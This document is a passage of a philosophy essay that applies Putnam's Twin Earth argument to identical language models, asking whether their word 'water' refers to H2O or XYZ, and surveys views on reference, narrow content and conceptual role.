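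### The place and the user

What some outputs mean clearly depends on where the program is used. Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary program, Lockdown, that assesses whether it is safe to go outdoors. When Albert runs it in Oslo, "safe" means safe in Oslo, and when Beth runs it in Stockholm, it means safe in Stockholm. They ask what makes an output depend on place in this way, but don't settle the question.

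On Putnam's account, what "water" refers to depends on where the speaker's community uses the word, and it doesn't change with every trip. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth and called the contents of a glass "water" on his first day, he would be making a mistake, although a long stay might change what he means. So although Putnam compared "water" to words like "here", it doesn't work as "safe" does in Lockdown. Lockdown also receives local data about weather and crime, whereas a text-only model receives nothing from its surroundings except the prompt. If the user is on one planet and the computer is on the other, it isn't clear which planet counts as the place of use.

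A model's words may get their reference from its user. If someone writes "My cat Biscuit won't eat" and the model replies "Has Biscuit had any water today?", then "Biscuit" in the reply refers to the user's cat, if it refers to anything, because the model can only have got that referent from the user. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch accepts that a chatbot could pick up a name's reference this way, but he thinks it would last only for that chat, because most systems don't add what users write to their training data.

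"Water" is different from "Biscuit" because the model had the word before the conversation began. People sometimes switch to the other person's use of a familiar word. A British visitor who knows that Americans use "chips" for crisps may tell an American host that there are chips in the cupboard, meaning crisps. She switches because she has noticed the difference, whereas Oscar, on his first day, hasn't noticed one and goes on using his own word. The Earth model is in Oscar's position, because a prompt from Twin Earth could be exactly the same as one from Earth. If a user wrote "In this chat, 'water' means the liquid in my glass, whatever it is", it would be reasonable to take the reply as being about XYZ.

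Cappelen and Dever give users a more general role. They think we should choose the theory of reference for AI systems that would give the people interpreting those systems the most knowledge. One of their examples is a program that reports on the American economy and gradually starts relying mainly on data from California. Whether "the economy" in its reports then refers to the American or the Californian economy may depend on what its users want to know.

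This principle seems to favour H2O even when the user lives on Twin Earth. Suppose the Earth model tells a user there that "water" puts out fires. If the user takes this to be about XYZ, the user's belief is true. But nobody who wrote the training text had ever seen XYZ put out a fire, so the text is no evidence about XYZ unless the user already knows that the two liquids behave alike. If the user instead takes the sentence to be about H2O, it passes on something the writers knew. So even a theory that starts from the user's interests can imply that the model's word "water" refers to H2O.

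### The designers

Designers matter more for programs that do one job. The running example in Cappelen and Dever's book is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses loan applicants. It trains on thousands of old cases that a programmer has labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and its weights change to bring its judgements closer to the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that its outputs are about high risk because its training targeted that property. On this view, training fixes what the outputs refer to, just as pointing at a glass of water fixes what "water" refers to when people introduce the word.

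Even here, it isn't obvious whether the designers' intentions count. Suppose the programmer mistakenly labels three people who repaid their loans "high risk". On one version of the proposal, the program is about whatever the cases with that label have in common, which would be the odd property of being either high risk or one of those three people. On another version, it is about the property the programmer had in mind, and the mistakes don't matter. Cappelen and Dever mention both versions and leave the choice open.

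A language model has no labels of this kind. Training adjusts its weights to make the next word in the text more probable, so the nearest thing to a label is the word an author wrote. The authors are therefore in the programmer's position, and on Earth they had H2O in mind and were in fact writing about H2O.

The engineers on Twin Earth who train a model on Earth's books don't decide what each word will refer to. They probably intend something like a model that uses words as the books do. If so, what the model's "water" refers to depends on what the books' authors referred to, and the table's entry of XYZ for the designers is wrong. The entry is right only if the engineers have a specific intention about "water", and it is doubtful that even this would be enough. Privately deciding that a model's "water" names XYZ, without changing the text, the weights or how anyone uses the model, seems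 no more effective than deciding that a printed encyclopedia's "water" names gin.

### The authors

Koch gives the fullest argument that a model inherits reference from the people who wrote its training text. To make his task harder, he assumes that language models have no mental states, so he has to show that reference can pass to the model without the intention that Kripke required.

Koch's argument depends on when the intention is needed. People who have learned a name usually use it automatically, without forming an intention about its reference each time, and it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. A model without intentions meets this condition trivially. Learning a name requires more, because something must ensure that the learner goes on using it as others did. An intention does this for people, and Koch argues that design does it for language models, because engineers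 build them to use words as they are used in the training text. Kripke required the intention to rule out cases like the aardvark, and copying existing usage also rules them out.

He extends the argument from names to words like "water" because Kripke thought both get their reference the same way. Someone introduces the word for a sample, and others pick up the word.

Training only makes a model reproduce patterns of words, and the patterns are the same on both planets, but Luke's intention is no more specific about the referent. He intends to use "Peano" for whoever the article was about, and he would have had the same intention if it had been about someone else. In both cases the learner copies a use, and the referent depends on whose use it was. It is still doubtful whether copying by design is close enough to intending to conform. Koch shows that copying by design would also prevent new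 uses, but that will not satisfy someone who thinks reference requires a mind.

A rival theory by the British philosopher Gareth Evans gives the same result. For Evans, a name refers to the main source of the information that a speaker associates with it. Koch adapts this to models by treating the statistics of the words around a name as the information. The Earth model's statistics for "water" come from people who were dealing with H2O, and sending the weights to Twin Earth doesn't change that source.

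The best general answer for a model that people have moved is therefore that its words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. On Twin Earth, the Earth model is wrong if it calls a glass of XYZ "water", unless the conversation has given the word a new referent.

If history fixes reference, then deleting a duplicate file could, awkwardly, change what a model's words refer to. Suppose a company on Twin Earth stores both the Earth model and the Twin Earth model. Its storage software detects that the files are identical, keeps the copy from Earth and deletes the other. Customers who ask for the Twin Earth model now get answers computed from a file that came from Earth. If reference follows the physical copy, their model's "water" has changed from referring to XYZ to referring to H2O. It would be more sensible to say that the company still offers two models that share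 a file. But then reference depends partly on which model people think they are using, and not only on the history of the model's weights.

### Why H2O and not oxygen?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history explains less than it seems to. He uses a contrastive theory of explanation, on which asking why something happened always means asking why it happened instead of something else, and a good answer names a difference between the two.

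His example is paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. Suppose John has paresis and José and Maryan don't. If John is the only one of them who had untreated syphilis, this explains why he got paresis and they didn't, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get it.

Ostertag applies the same test to "water". He accepts that the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ on Earth because H2O is part of the word's history there and XYZ isn't. But this history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every glass, river and raindrop that people ever called "water" contained oxygen, so oxygen is part of the word's history too.

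He considers several ways to repair the account.

1. *The use of "water" traces back to H2O and not to oxygen.* This fails because any chain of uses that leads back to H2O also leads back to the oxygen in it. Adding a naming ceremony doesn't help, since oxygen would have been present there as well.
2. *Speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" when H2O is present and not when oxygen is.* Chemists who are in the presence of H2O are also in the presence of oxygen, so this fails for the same reason.
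3. *Chemists use "water" only for pure samples of H2O, never for pure samples of oxygen.* This does distinguish the two, but it isn't true. Chemists also ask for a glass of water, and drinking water isn't pure.
4. *Chemists use "water" only for pure H2O when they are talking science.* The account must now explain how ordinary speakers defer to just those conversations. Chemists also vary in their scientific talk. For a warm bath that keeps a reaction at a steady temperature, they accept water with the usual mixture of isotopes, but an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes may call for something more specific.

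Putnam's original account offers a simpler repair, because it applies "water" to whatever is the same *liquid* as the sample. Pure oxygen is a gas at room temperature, so no one would call it the same liquid as the contents of a glass, and we can exclude it without help from chemists. As Ostertag would be right to point out, this relies on more than history, because someone has to be using the word for a liquid and not for an ingredient. But ordinary text reflects that use when it describes people pouring, drinking and spilling water. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that using a word to refer may require some grasp of such connections, so the repair fits what they say.

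Another reply on behalf of models is that the people who wrote the corpus already used "water" for H2O and not for oxygen, however they managed it. If a model inherits the word from them, its reference is already settled, just as Luke can use "Peano" without working out whether it names the man or his left hand. The question of why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen then becomes a question about how human words refer, which everyone has to answer.

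Ostertag would question whether models inherit reference. On his reading of Kripke, my use of "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person I learned it from referred to Nixon and because I intend to refer to the same person. Without that intention, the chain of reference is broken. He accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds. He, Mandelkern and Linzen all think that the role of intentions matters and is unsettled, and they differ mainly in how hopeful they are.

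### Does the contrast between the planets survive?

The objection about oxygen doesn't show that the two models' words refer to the same thing. Suppose history only narrows the candidates, leaving H2O, hydrogen and oxygen on Earth, and XYZ and its ingredients on Twin Earth. Some further factor selects one candidate from each list. If the lists have nothing in common, the two words refer to different things whatever that factor is. They could refer to the same thing only if XYZ shared an ingredient with H2O and the word named that ingredient, which nobody believes. The variation in chemists' usage doesn't show that the words refer to the same thing either, because XYZ isn't H2O with any mixture of isotopes.

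But the same objection causes more trouble if the alternative is broader than H2O instead of narrower. Every sample of H2O in the word's history was also a sample of clear, drinkable liquid, so why does "water" refer to H2O and not to clear, drinkable liquid in general? If it referred to the broader kind, it would also apply to XYZ, although XYZ never appeared in its history. Both models' words would then have the same referent, and all four entries in the truth table would be "true". Many words do apply to things that weren't in their history, as "umbrella" applies to umbrellas made of materials that didn't exist when people first used the word.

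History can't rule out that "water" refers to a broader kind that includes both H2O and XYZ, because that kind is part of the word's history on both planets. History explains why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ only if we have already decided that the word names a substance with a particular make-up. Putnam decided this because he judged that travellers from Earth, after analysing the liquid on Twin Earth, would conclude that there was no water there.

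## What do the two models share if some content is internal?

The Earth model and the Twin Earth model perform the same computations on the same prompts. Someone who accepts that their words refer to different liquids may still think the models share something that counts as meaning. Both associate "water" with rain and thirst, and both would recommend "water" for a wilting plant. Philosophers who believe in narrow content try to explain what duplicates share and why it counts as content.

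The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an influential argument that internal content must exist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of it, people act as they do because of what they believe and want, so the content of their beliefs and desires helps to cause their behaviour. But what a thing can cause depends only on what it is like inside. An astronaut who lifts 100 kilograms on the Moon isn't stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth, because a fair comparison has to be made in the same place. Oscar and Twin Oscar are alike inside, so the content that makes each of them reach for a glass must be the same. Their wide content differs, so the shared content must be something else.

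Language models fit this argument well. If both models continue "she was thirsty and drank a glass of" with "water", the calculation is the same on both planets, and knowing which liquid the writers of the training text drank would not help anyone predict the result. Burge replied that explanations often classify things by their normal surroundings. Even if a surgeon could swap a heart for an organ that pumps waste, it would still be reasonable to call them different organs. Fodor later gave up the idea that narrow content matters for psychology. The two models share their weights and activations, so the dispute is about whether what they share represents anything.

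### Fodor's function

Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function that takes an environment and returns a wide content. For "water":

f(Earth) = H2O

f(Twin Earth) = XYZ

Oscar and Twin Oscar share f but grew up in different environments. The relevant environment is the one where the speaker acquired the word. For a language model, it would be the environment of the people who wrote the corpus.

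The philosopher Stephen White proposed a similar function with two steps. It first takes the environment where the thinker acquired the concept, then the one where the thinker is using it. This suits language models because training and use are separate events. The first step determines which liquid "water" refers to, and the second determines which glass "this glass" refers to. The authors, designers, user and place of use might each help fix what a model's word refers to, so on this view they are rival candidates for the function's input.

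The function alone doesn't make any sentence true or false. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ. When Oscar and Twin Oscar both think "Lake Superior is full of water", Oscar is wrong and Twin Oscar is right, although both thoughts have the same narrow content.

The shared content is also hard to state in English, because the English word "water" already refers to H2O. Some philosophers put the words in brackets, so that "[water is wet]" stands for whatever someone who believes that water is wet shares with their duplicates. But Oscar and an expert chemist both believe that water is wet, so the brackets would give them the same narrow content although they reason about water very differently. The brackets would also give the same content to a model trained on books from before 1780 and a current model, although only the current model can explain electrolysis.

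A more serious problem is that a function can pair any contexts with any contents. The letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German, so there is a function that maps England to presents and Germany to poison. Nobody would conclude that English and German speakers share a meaning. To be more than a list of this kind, f has to come from something in the models that explains why Earth yields H2O and Twin Earth yields XYZ. The encyclopedia makes a related point, that we should be interested in the procedure a mind uses to get from contexts to contents. But a language model never takes a planet as input or gives a liquid as output. Fodor's account therefore guarantees that the two models share something but doesn't specify what it is.

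### Primary and secondary intensions

On Chalmers's account, the shared content can be true or false by itself. The account depends on two ways of thinking about a planet with XYZ in its lakes.

We can consider a situation in which our lakes hold XYZ as actual or as counterfactual. We consider it as actual if we suppose that our lakes have always held XYZ and that our chemists made a mistake, in which case water is XYZ. We consider it as counterfactual if we accept that our lakes hold H2O and ask what would have been true if they had held XYZ. They wouldn't have contained water.

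The primary intension of a sentence gives its truth value in each situation considered as actual. The secondary intension gives its truth value in each situation considered as counterfactual, after the speaker's real surroundings have settled what the words refer to. The following table applies these definitions to "Water is H2O".

| Liquid in the speaker's own lakes | Truth in a world whose lakes hold H2O | Truth in a world whose lakes hold XYZ |
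|---|---|---|
| H2O (Earth) | true | true |
| XYZ (Twin Earth) | false | false |

Each row is a secondary intension. On Earth, "water" refers to H2O, which is H2O in every world, so the sentence is true throughout the row. On Twin Earth, "water" refers to XYZ, which isn't H2O in any world, so the sentence is false throughout that row. The primary intension is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the lakes in the speaker's world and the world in question hold the same liquid. It is true for Earth and false for Twin Earth.

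If both models' words have intensions, the models differ in which row applies to them but share the diagonal. "The lakes contain water" has a different diagonal, which is true for both planets. The sentence's Earth row is true for a world with H2O in its lakes and false for one with XYZ. So the models share something that distinguishes one sentence from another and makes each true in some situations and false in others. This deserves to be called meaning more than Fodor's function does.

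According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we find a sentence's primary intension by supposing that some situation is actual and working out whether the sentence follows. The description can't contain "water" or any other word open to a Twin Earth story. We could try something similar with a model by asking "Suppose chemists find that the liquid in our rivers is made of two gases. Is it water?" and then asking the same about a liquid made of five metals. A model that said yes both times would be using the word as Oscar does. The two models would give these answers with the same probabilities, so the test would have the same result on both planets. The answers would only be evidence, because a primary intension depends on what follows from the description, and a weak model may get that wrong.

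Robert Stalnaker suggested another way to construct the diagonal, which is to imagine the same internal state in many environments, work out what it would mean in each, and check whether it would be true there. Ned Block and Stalnaker pointed out that, in another creature, the state Oscar expresses as "Water is wet" could mean that dogs have fur. We can exclude such cases by requiring the state to keep its narrow content, but narrow content is what we were trying to find. Chalmers's method avoids this circle because it starts from the thinker's reasoning, but it may not apply to things that don't reason. The encyclopedia raises this worry about animals, and it applies to language models too.

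### Where is "here" for a language model?

If both planets exist, "the clear liquid that fills the lakes" describes H2O and XYZ equally well. Putnam's description therefore has to end with "around here". Chalmers accounts for this by giving each situation a centre, a particular individual at a particular time. Oscar's centre is easy to find. But Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, ask what location "here" could name for a language model.

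The same weights may be running on thousands of machines in several countries. In the earlier case where engineers send the Earth model to Twin Earth, the computer is on Twin Earth, but the people who wrote the training text lived on Earth. The primary intension of "water" picks out XYZ if we put the centre at the computer, and H2O if we put it among the writers.

A defender could interpret the model's "here" as the location of the authors whose text it was trained on. Their books often use the word, as when a diarist writes that it rained here all week, and a model that continues the diary will use it as the diarist did. It doesn't matter which author we choose, because they all lived on Earth and "here" only has to be precise enough to pick out a planet.

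The defender could also replace "here" with a description of causes. Chalmers suggests that a thinker with no senses could still think of something as "the entity causing this thought". A language model's version might be "the liquid that led people to write 'water' in the text I learned from". This would pick out H2O for the Earth model and XYZ for the Twin Earth model. But nothing written before 1780 mentions language models or their training, so it is doubtful that either model could represent itself this way. We can describe the models like this, but an internalist needs the description to be internal to the models.

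### Meaning as links between words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning doesn't depend mainly on reference. They use the example of a postage stamp. A country might have stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that exist only online. Nobody has considered all these possibilities, so a list of possible referents can't be what gives us the concept. A stamp is roughly something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The meaning of "stamp" depends on its links to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and if people start paying in a new way, its meaning shifts too.

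According to this view, called conceptual role theory or inferential role theory, meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, so we can't tell what its words mean from its training data or architecture. The two models have the same internal states, so their words have the same roles. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, so the two models could share nearly all of a word's meaning even if its referent differed.

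Piantadosi and Hill also disagree with Putnam about "water". They say the word had some meaning before anyone knew about H2O, and that the people who made the discovery enriched the concept and even revised its reference. Putnam held that the reference stayed the same. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model trained on text from before 1780 may use the word with a less specific reference than we do.

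A word's role can amount to very little. In the three-sentence counting model described earlier, "water" differs from "rain" only in being twice as common. A larger corpus separates them further because people write about pouring water and watching rain. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that large models learn much subtler relations, including a study in which a model trained only on text placed colour words at roughly the right distances from one another.

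Similar distances may not be enough for a shared conceptual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. A model should be able to infer "the jug isn't empty" from "the jug is full of water", not just place "jug" near "water". This requirement doesn't count against the claim that the twins share a role, because they get the same inferences right and wrong.

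The theory has trouble with models that are nearly the same. If every inference belongs to a word's role, any change in what a model has learned changes the meaning of almost every word. Models from two training runs that differ only by rounding errors would then strictly have no meanings in common. We could require only similar roles, but we would need to say how similar. Block, who developed the theory, also asked whether a role is really content, because a pattern of inferences doesn't by itself determine what would make a sentence true.

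### Søgaard's six positions

Researchers disagree about whether language models have any meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The paper presents the conceptual role view and inherited reference as replies to the sceptics.

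Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies the views by whether they credit models with inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) and referential semantics (relations between text and the world). He finds five positions in the literature and defends a sixth. The table adds what each position implies for the Earth model and the Twin Earth model.

| Position | "Water" in the two models |
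|---|---|
| Models have only syntax | No meaning in either |
| Inferential semantics only | Same role, no referent |
| Inferential semantics, and reference through a structural match with the world | Same role, and the same referent or referents |
| Inferential semantics, and reference through the history of words | Same role, different referents |
| Inferential semantics, with reference only for chatbots trained on human feedback | Same role, and no referent until feedback makes them chatbots |
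| Inferential semantics, and reference through both structure and history | Same role; the referent depends on which factor fixes "water" |

Søgaard doubts that the syntax-only position differs much from the inferential one. Models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to predict some of it, and predicting it well requires representing, for example, that a car is a vehicle.

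He defends a view that combines structure and history. He thinks structure more naturally fixes what colour words refer to, and history what names refer to. He does not say whether "water" is more like a colour word or a name. Putnam and Kripke would group it with names. If it belongs with colour words, both twins' "water" would refer to whatever looks and behaves like water.

Søgaard also uses identical models to argue against views that rely on outside causes. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that training it as a chatbot leaves its weights unchanged. On the chatbots-only view, the model understands language after this training but didn't before, and people could download both versions, which would differ only in their histories. Søgaard finds this absurd. In another of his examples, two companies adjust copies of one model, one to make it non-sexist and the other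 to make it socialist, and end up with the same weights. He asks whether identical outputs from the two would mean different things.

Someone who thinks the Earth model refers to H2O and the Twin Earth model to XYZ has to accept that identical outputs can mean different things. This is easier to accept than Søgaard's chatbot example, which is absurd mainly because one copy understands language and the other doesn't. Putnam never said that Oscar and Twin Oscar differ in this way.

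He also describes the reverse of Twin Earth, in which two models learn from the same text but differ internally because they start from different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the link between "slam" and "door" while the other relies on "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, and their shared training history can't explain why. This is a good reason to think that an account of what models' words mean needs an internal part, even if history determines what the words refer to.

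### Relations that fit too many worlds

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for any theory that relies on relations alone. Suppose all we know is that one thing feeds a second and the second feeds a third, as rain feeds rivers and rivers feed the sea. If "feeds" can stand for any relation, a spoon, a Tuesday and the number 7 also fit, because we can define a relation that holds between the spoon and Tuesday and between Tuesday and 7. Almost any collection with enough members will fit a pattern in this way, so we learn almost nothing from the pattern about what the words refer to.

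Søgaard replies that we can't invent the relations in a language model. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely the words are related. He also requires that we can interpret the relations, such as being a kind of something or being far away in space. This reply excludes the spoon and the Tuesday but not XYZ, which falls as rain and fills rivers on Twin Earth.

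Søgaard's evidence for reference has the same limit. Researchers have matched words across two languages without a dictionary by lining up the patterns of relations that models learned from each. Others have matched words with images. He concludes that models have "weak referential semantics", which relates words to some representation of the world, as opposed to "strong referential semantics", which relates them to the world itself. But the same method would match Earth's "water" with Twin Earth's "eau", and a photograph of XYZ would match the word as well as a photograph of H2O. So the two models share their weak reference, and we can't use it to work out which liquid either model's word is about.

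The problem gets worse if we try to state the shared content in words. "The clear liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes" contains "liquid", "sky" and "lake", each of which might also have wide content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical twin whose community uses "liquid" for very fine-grained solids. We could replace each word with a description, but the descriptions would contain more words of the same kind.

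Chalmers thinks people have two kinds of concept that avoid this regress. Some come from experience, such as the concepts of colour and space. Others are structural, such as the concepts of logic, mathematics and cause. A thinker that had only text would lack most of the concepts from experience, so its content would be almost pure structure. Newman's objection is therefore a bigger problem for language models than for people, though the concept of cause helps to exclude invented relations like the one between the spoon and Tuesday.

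One way to answer the problem of wording is to treat narrowness as a matter of degree. According to the encyclopedia, one content is narrower than another if we have to imagine a stranger world to find a duplicate who lacks it. Both models could share the content "the clear liquid that people call 'water'", which isn't perfectly narrow but can be stated in ordinary words. The description should fit both H2O and XYZ, because content that twins share has to be compatible with both planets. It would be too broad if it also fitted gin and sand, but a longer, more varied corpus makes that less likely.

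### Judging output true or false

Baggio and Murphy are internalists, but they don't think the models' words have the same meanings as ours. They start from the practical concern that if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano isn't about anyone, we can't call the biography's mistakes false. A sentence such as "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only because of how readers interpret it.

They accept that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument works for a narrow class of words, mainly names and words for natural kinds. It is much less clear what the history of "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. "Here" and "us" refer only if the speaker is somewhere and has someone in mind.

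They also give an example in which two men, John and James, are hunting each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. They argue that no single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so our descriptions reflect how people think about events and not just the events themselves. Someone who believes in reference could answer that there were two chases, but would have to explain what makes them distinct.

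Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection applies even to names. They think words are instructions to the mind's systems for thought, planning and reasoning. Luke's text message and the ants' trail consist of the same marks, but we treat them differently because we suspect that Luke intended to communicate something. Baggio and Murphy think that language models can't form such intentions and lack the mental systems that connect words with the world, so neither the models nor their words refer. If they are right, having the same weights isn't enough for the twins to share human-like meanings. Søgaard nevertheless counts Baggio and Murphy among those who accept inferential semantics in models.

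They suggest that a model's text can be about something even if the model can't refer to it, so that we can still call its output false. If a model summarises articles about electrons, its summary is about what it would be about if a person had written it, and we can check it against the facts about electrons.

This works for electrons because they are the same kind of thing wherever the reader lives. On the two planets, the result depends on which person we imagine. Suppose both models say "There is water in this glass" about a glass of H2O. If we imagine a writer from each model's home planet, and Putnam is right about such writers, only the Earth model's sentence is true, which is also the result if history fixes reference. If we imagine a writer from the reader's planet, both sentences are true for a reader on Earth and false for a reader on Twin Earth. Baggio and Murphy say elsewhere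 that we can judge a model's text only in relation to our own language capacity, which favours imagining a writer from the reader's planet. But then whether a sentence is true depends partly on who reads it, which is close to the result they wanted to avoid.

### The case against narrow content in general

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue in their book *Narrow Content* (2018) that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless", as Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) summarise the thesis in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*. They allow that we can assign the same content to duplicates, but argue that such an assignment is unlikely to be useful. To be useful, in their view, it must at least give each thought the right truth value in its actual circumstances.

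Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020), in *Précis of narrow content*, describe contents as functions from indices to truth values, or as things that determine such functions. An index is a list of the facts needed to decide whether a thought is true. It must include the thinker as well as the possible world. Suppose that Varnsen and his duplicate are in identical offices in the same world, and each thinks "I am in room 250", but only Varnsen is right. Similar cases show that the index must also include the time.

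Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's next example is Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. One half has a thought about the philosopher Kit Fine and the other has an identical thought about a wax copy of him. Each half thinks "Kit is human", and only one is right. The two thoughts share a person, world and time, so narrow content with only these three entries in its index gives them the same truth value and gets one wrong. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne offer a new case for each entry we add to the index, until the only entries left that would work, such as the individual thought itself, lead to what they consider an unattractive form of relativism.

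A chatbot can come close to Mirror Man's situation. Companies often process prompts from many users together. Suppose two users, each with a cat called Biscuit, send the same message at the same moment, and the model tells both "Biscuit is asleep". If only one of the cats is asleep, only one reply is true, even though the weights, activations and time are the same.

We can answer this by treating each conversation as a separate speaker. Some critics similarly argue that Mirror Man's two halves are two thinkers, and the move is more plausible for chatbots. Baggio and Murphy suggest that if anything belongs to our linguistic community, it is the character a model plays in a conversation, not the model itself. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other cases that this answer doesn't cover.

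Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that *Narrow Content* doesn't separate thoughts with "I" or "here" from other thoughts, so many of its cases don't bear on whether content is narrow. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also thinks the book's framework suits the question badly, but argues that a more traditional one makes the case against internalism stronger. Chalmers would let a thought's content depend on which particular thought it is, as long as that is an internal matter. This saves a kind of internalism, but duplicates could then differ in content, so it wouldn't tell us what the Earth and Twin Earth models have in common.

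Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, makes the reply that fits language models best. He questions whether we can find a separate thought in each half of Mirror Man's brain without first deciding what he believes as a whole. He also objects that the book largely neglects the use of content to explain and predict behaviour. Many people become internalists because Oscar and Twin Oscar would act alike if someone swapped their liquids, and neither would complain about his drink.

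The two models would also keep responding in the same way if someone swapped their users. Both associate "water" with properties such as being wet, drinkable and found in rivers, and knowing this can help us predict what either will write. Narrow content can be useful in this way even if it doesn't determine whether each sentence is true.

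## How reliable is the judgement that the two words differ in meaning?

Whether the Earth model's "water" also covers XYZ depends on whether Putnam was right to judge that XYZ isn't water. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on this judgement, and so do internalists who give the two models a shared primary intension. If "water" meant any clear, drinkable liquid, the two rows of their truth table for "Water is H2O" would be identical.

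*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) calls this judgement the standard intuition among philosophers of language. Arguments based on it led many of them to abandon the view that words like "water" refer to whatever fits the description speakers have in mind. Recent work questions the judgement by examining what a word is, what water is, and whether people outside philosophy agree with Putnam.

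### Is it one word or two?

Putnam asks whether the word "water" means the same on both planets. Miller (2025), in *'Water' and 'Water'*, points out that this question assumes there is only one word. If Oscar and Twin Oscar use two different words, a difference in meaning is no more surprising than the difference between "cat" and "dog".

Miller doubts that anything could make Oscar's "water" and Twin Oscar's "water" the same word. Having the same meaning isn't enough, since "doctor" and "physician" are two words, and Putnam thinks the meanings of "water" differ anyway. Having the same sound can't be required, since Oscar still uses the same word when a cold changes how he pronounces it.

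Some philosophers count two utterances as the same word only if both go back to the same first use. On this view, "water" on Earth and "water" on Twin Earth are different words, because each goes back to a first use on its own planet, even if those first uses match in every detail. Others deny that words exist apart from individual utterances, in which case Oscar's and Twin Oscar's utterances merely resemble each other.

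A defender of Putnam could say that the number of words doesn't matter, as long as the two speakers are alike inside and their utterances apply to different liquids. Miller replies that knowing a word is part of a person's psychology. If there are two words, Oscar knows one and Twin Oscar knows the other, so they aren't in the same psychological state. An internalist could then say that this psychological difference explains the difference in meaning.

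This reply helps the internalist less than it seems to. If the words differ because they began on different planets, then Oscar and Twin Oscar differ psychologically only because of something that happened long before they were born. An internalist who uses this difference to explain meaning is relying on the history of a community, which is what externalists say matters. Putnam could classify knowing a word as a wide state, like jealousy, and keep the claim that the two men share all their narrow states. Miller finds this unsatisfying because it treats knowing a word as a relation without saying what the relation is to. But Putnam doesn't need a theory of words to claim that two people are alike inside. Miller himself says that externalism may still be true, and that the story may still help make it persuasive.

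The two models don't necessarily share a word just because their tokenizer turns "water" into the same number, 3,000, on both planets. Many tokenizers give "water" and "Water" different numbers, and use one number for "bark" whether it means a dog's bark or a tree's. The Italian name for white spirit, a paint thinner, is "acquaragia", and a tokenizer that splits it after "acqua" would put the token for water in the name of a liquid that contains none.

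If a word's identity depends on its origin, the Earth model and the Twin Earth model have learned different words that share a token number. This doesn't affect the argument, because the weights are the same however we count the words. Even if we say that the models "know different words", engineers comparing the two files would find no corresponding difference.

### Does the argument need "water is H2O"?

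Whether people call a liquid water doesn't depend only on its H2O content. Brewed tea is more than 99 per cent H2O and sea water is about 96.5 per cent, but we call only the second water. *Water is not H2O* criticises the assumption that ordinary kinds such as water correspond neatly to scientific kinds. Externalists need some such link because it lets scientists discover what an ordinary word applies to.

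Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, tested whether chemists use the word "water" more strictly than other people, as might be expected. Their study, done in Italy, repeated and extended a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt. They asked chemists and laypeople, with 22 or 23 people in each group, to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain. For liquids that count as water, such as river water and mineral water, laypeople's estimates averaged 69 per cent and chemists' 96 per cent. For similar liquids that don't count as water, the averages were 51 and 68 per cent. The laypeople's figures are far too low (tap water is more than 99.9 per cent H2O), so they are evidence only of what people believe.

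Other participants rated how typical each liquid was as an example of water. Laypeople's ratings closely followed how central the liquid is to human life and were unrelated to the H2O estimates. Chemists' ratings also followed centrality, but adding the H2O estimates predicted their ratings slightly better. In a further test, 48 laypeople and 62 chemists were equally willing to call the water examples "a type of water", but the chemists were more likely to accept that the same liquids were "only partly water".

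Mazzuca and colleagues summarise a reply to findings like these from the philosopher Barbara Abbott. She thinks "water" is a vague term whose standards of purity vary, and that coffee is water with something added, which we call "coffee" because it has its own name. Whether or not she is right, the dispute is about how much else a liquid can contain and still be water. It has little bearing on XYZ, which contains no H2O. We can be unsure how much soil turns muddy water into mud and still be sure that white spirit isn't water.

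Isotopes raise a harder problem, because heavy water has the same chemical structure as ordinary water. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) discusses Deuterium Earth, an imaginary planet whose ocean consists of heavy water. Joseph LaPorte, who invented the example, uses it to argue that H2O content is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix what "water" refers to, and that nobody discovered that water is H2O. Massimi raises a difficulty for his account. Mandelkern and Linzen, by contrast, take it to be obvious that scientists discovered what water was and did not change the word's meaning.

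The Twin Earth argument only requires that XYZ fail Putnam's test of being the same liquid as our samples. XYZ fails whether the standard is "exactly H2O", "mostly H2O, with any isotopes" or one of many looser ones. We therefore don't need to settle whether heavy water passes, fails or is a borderline case.

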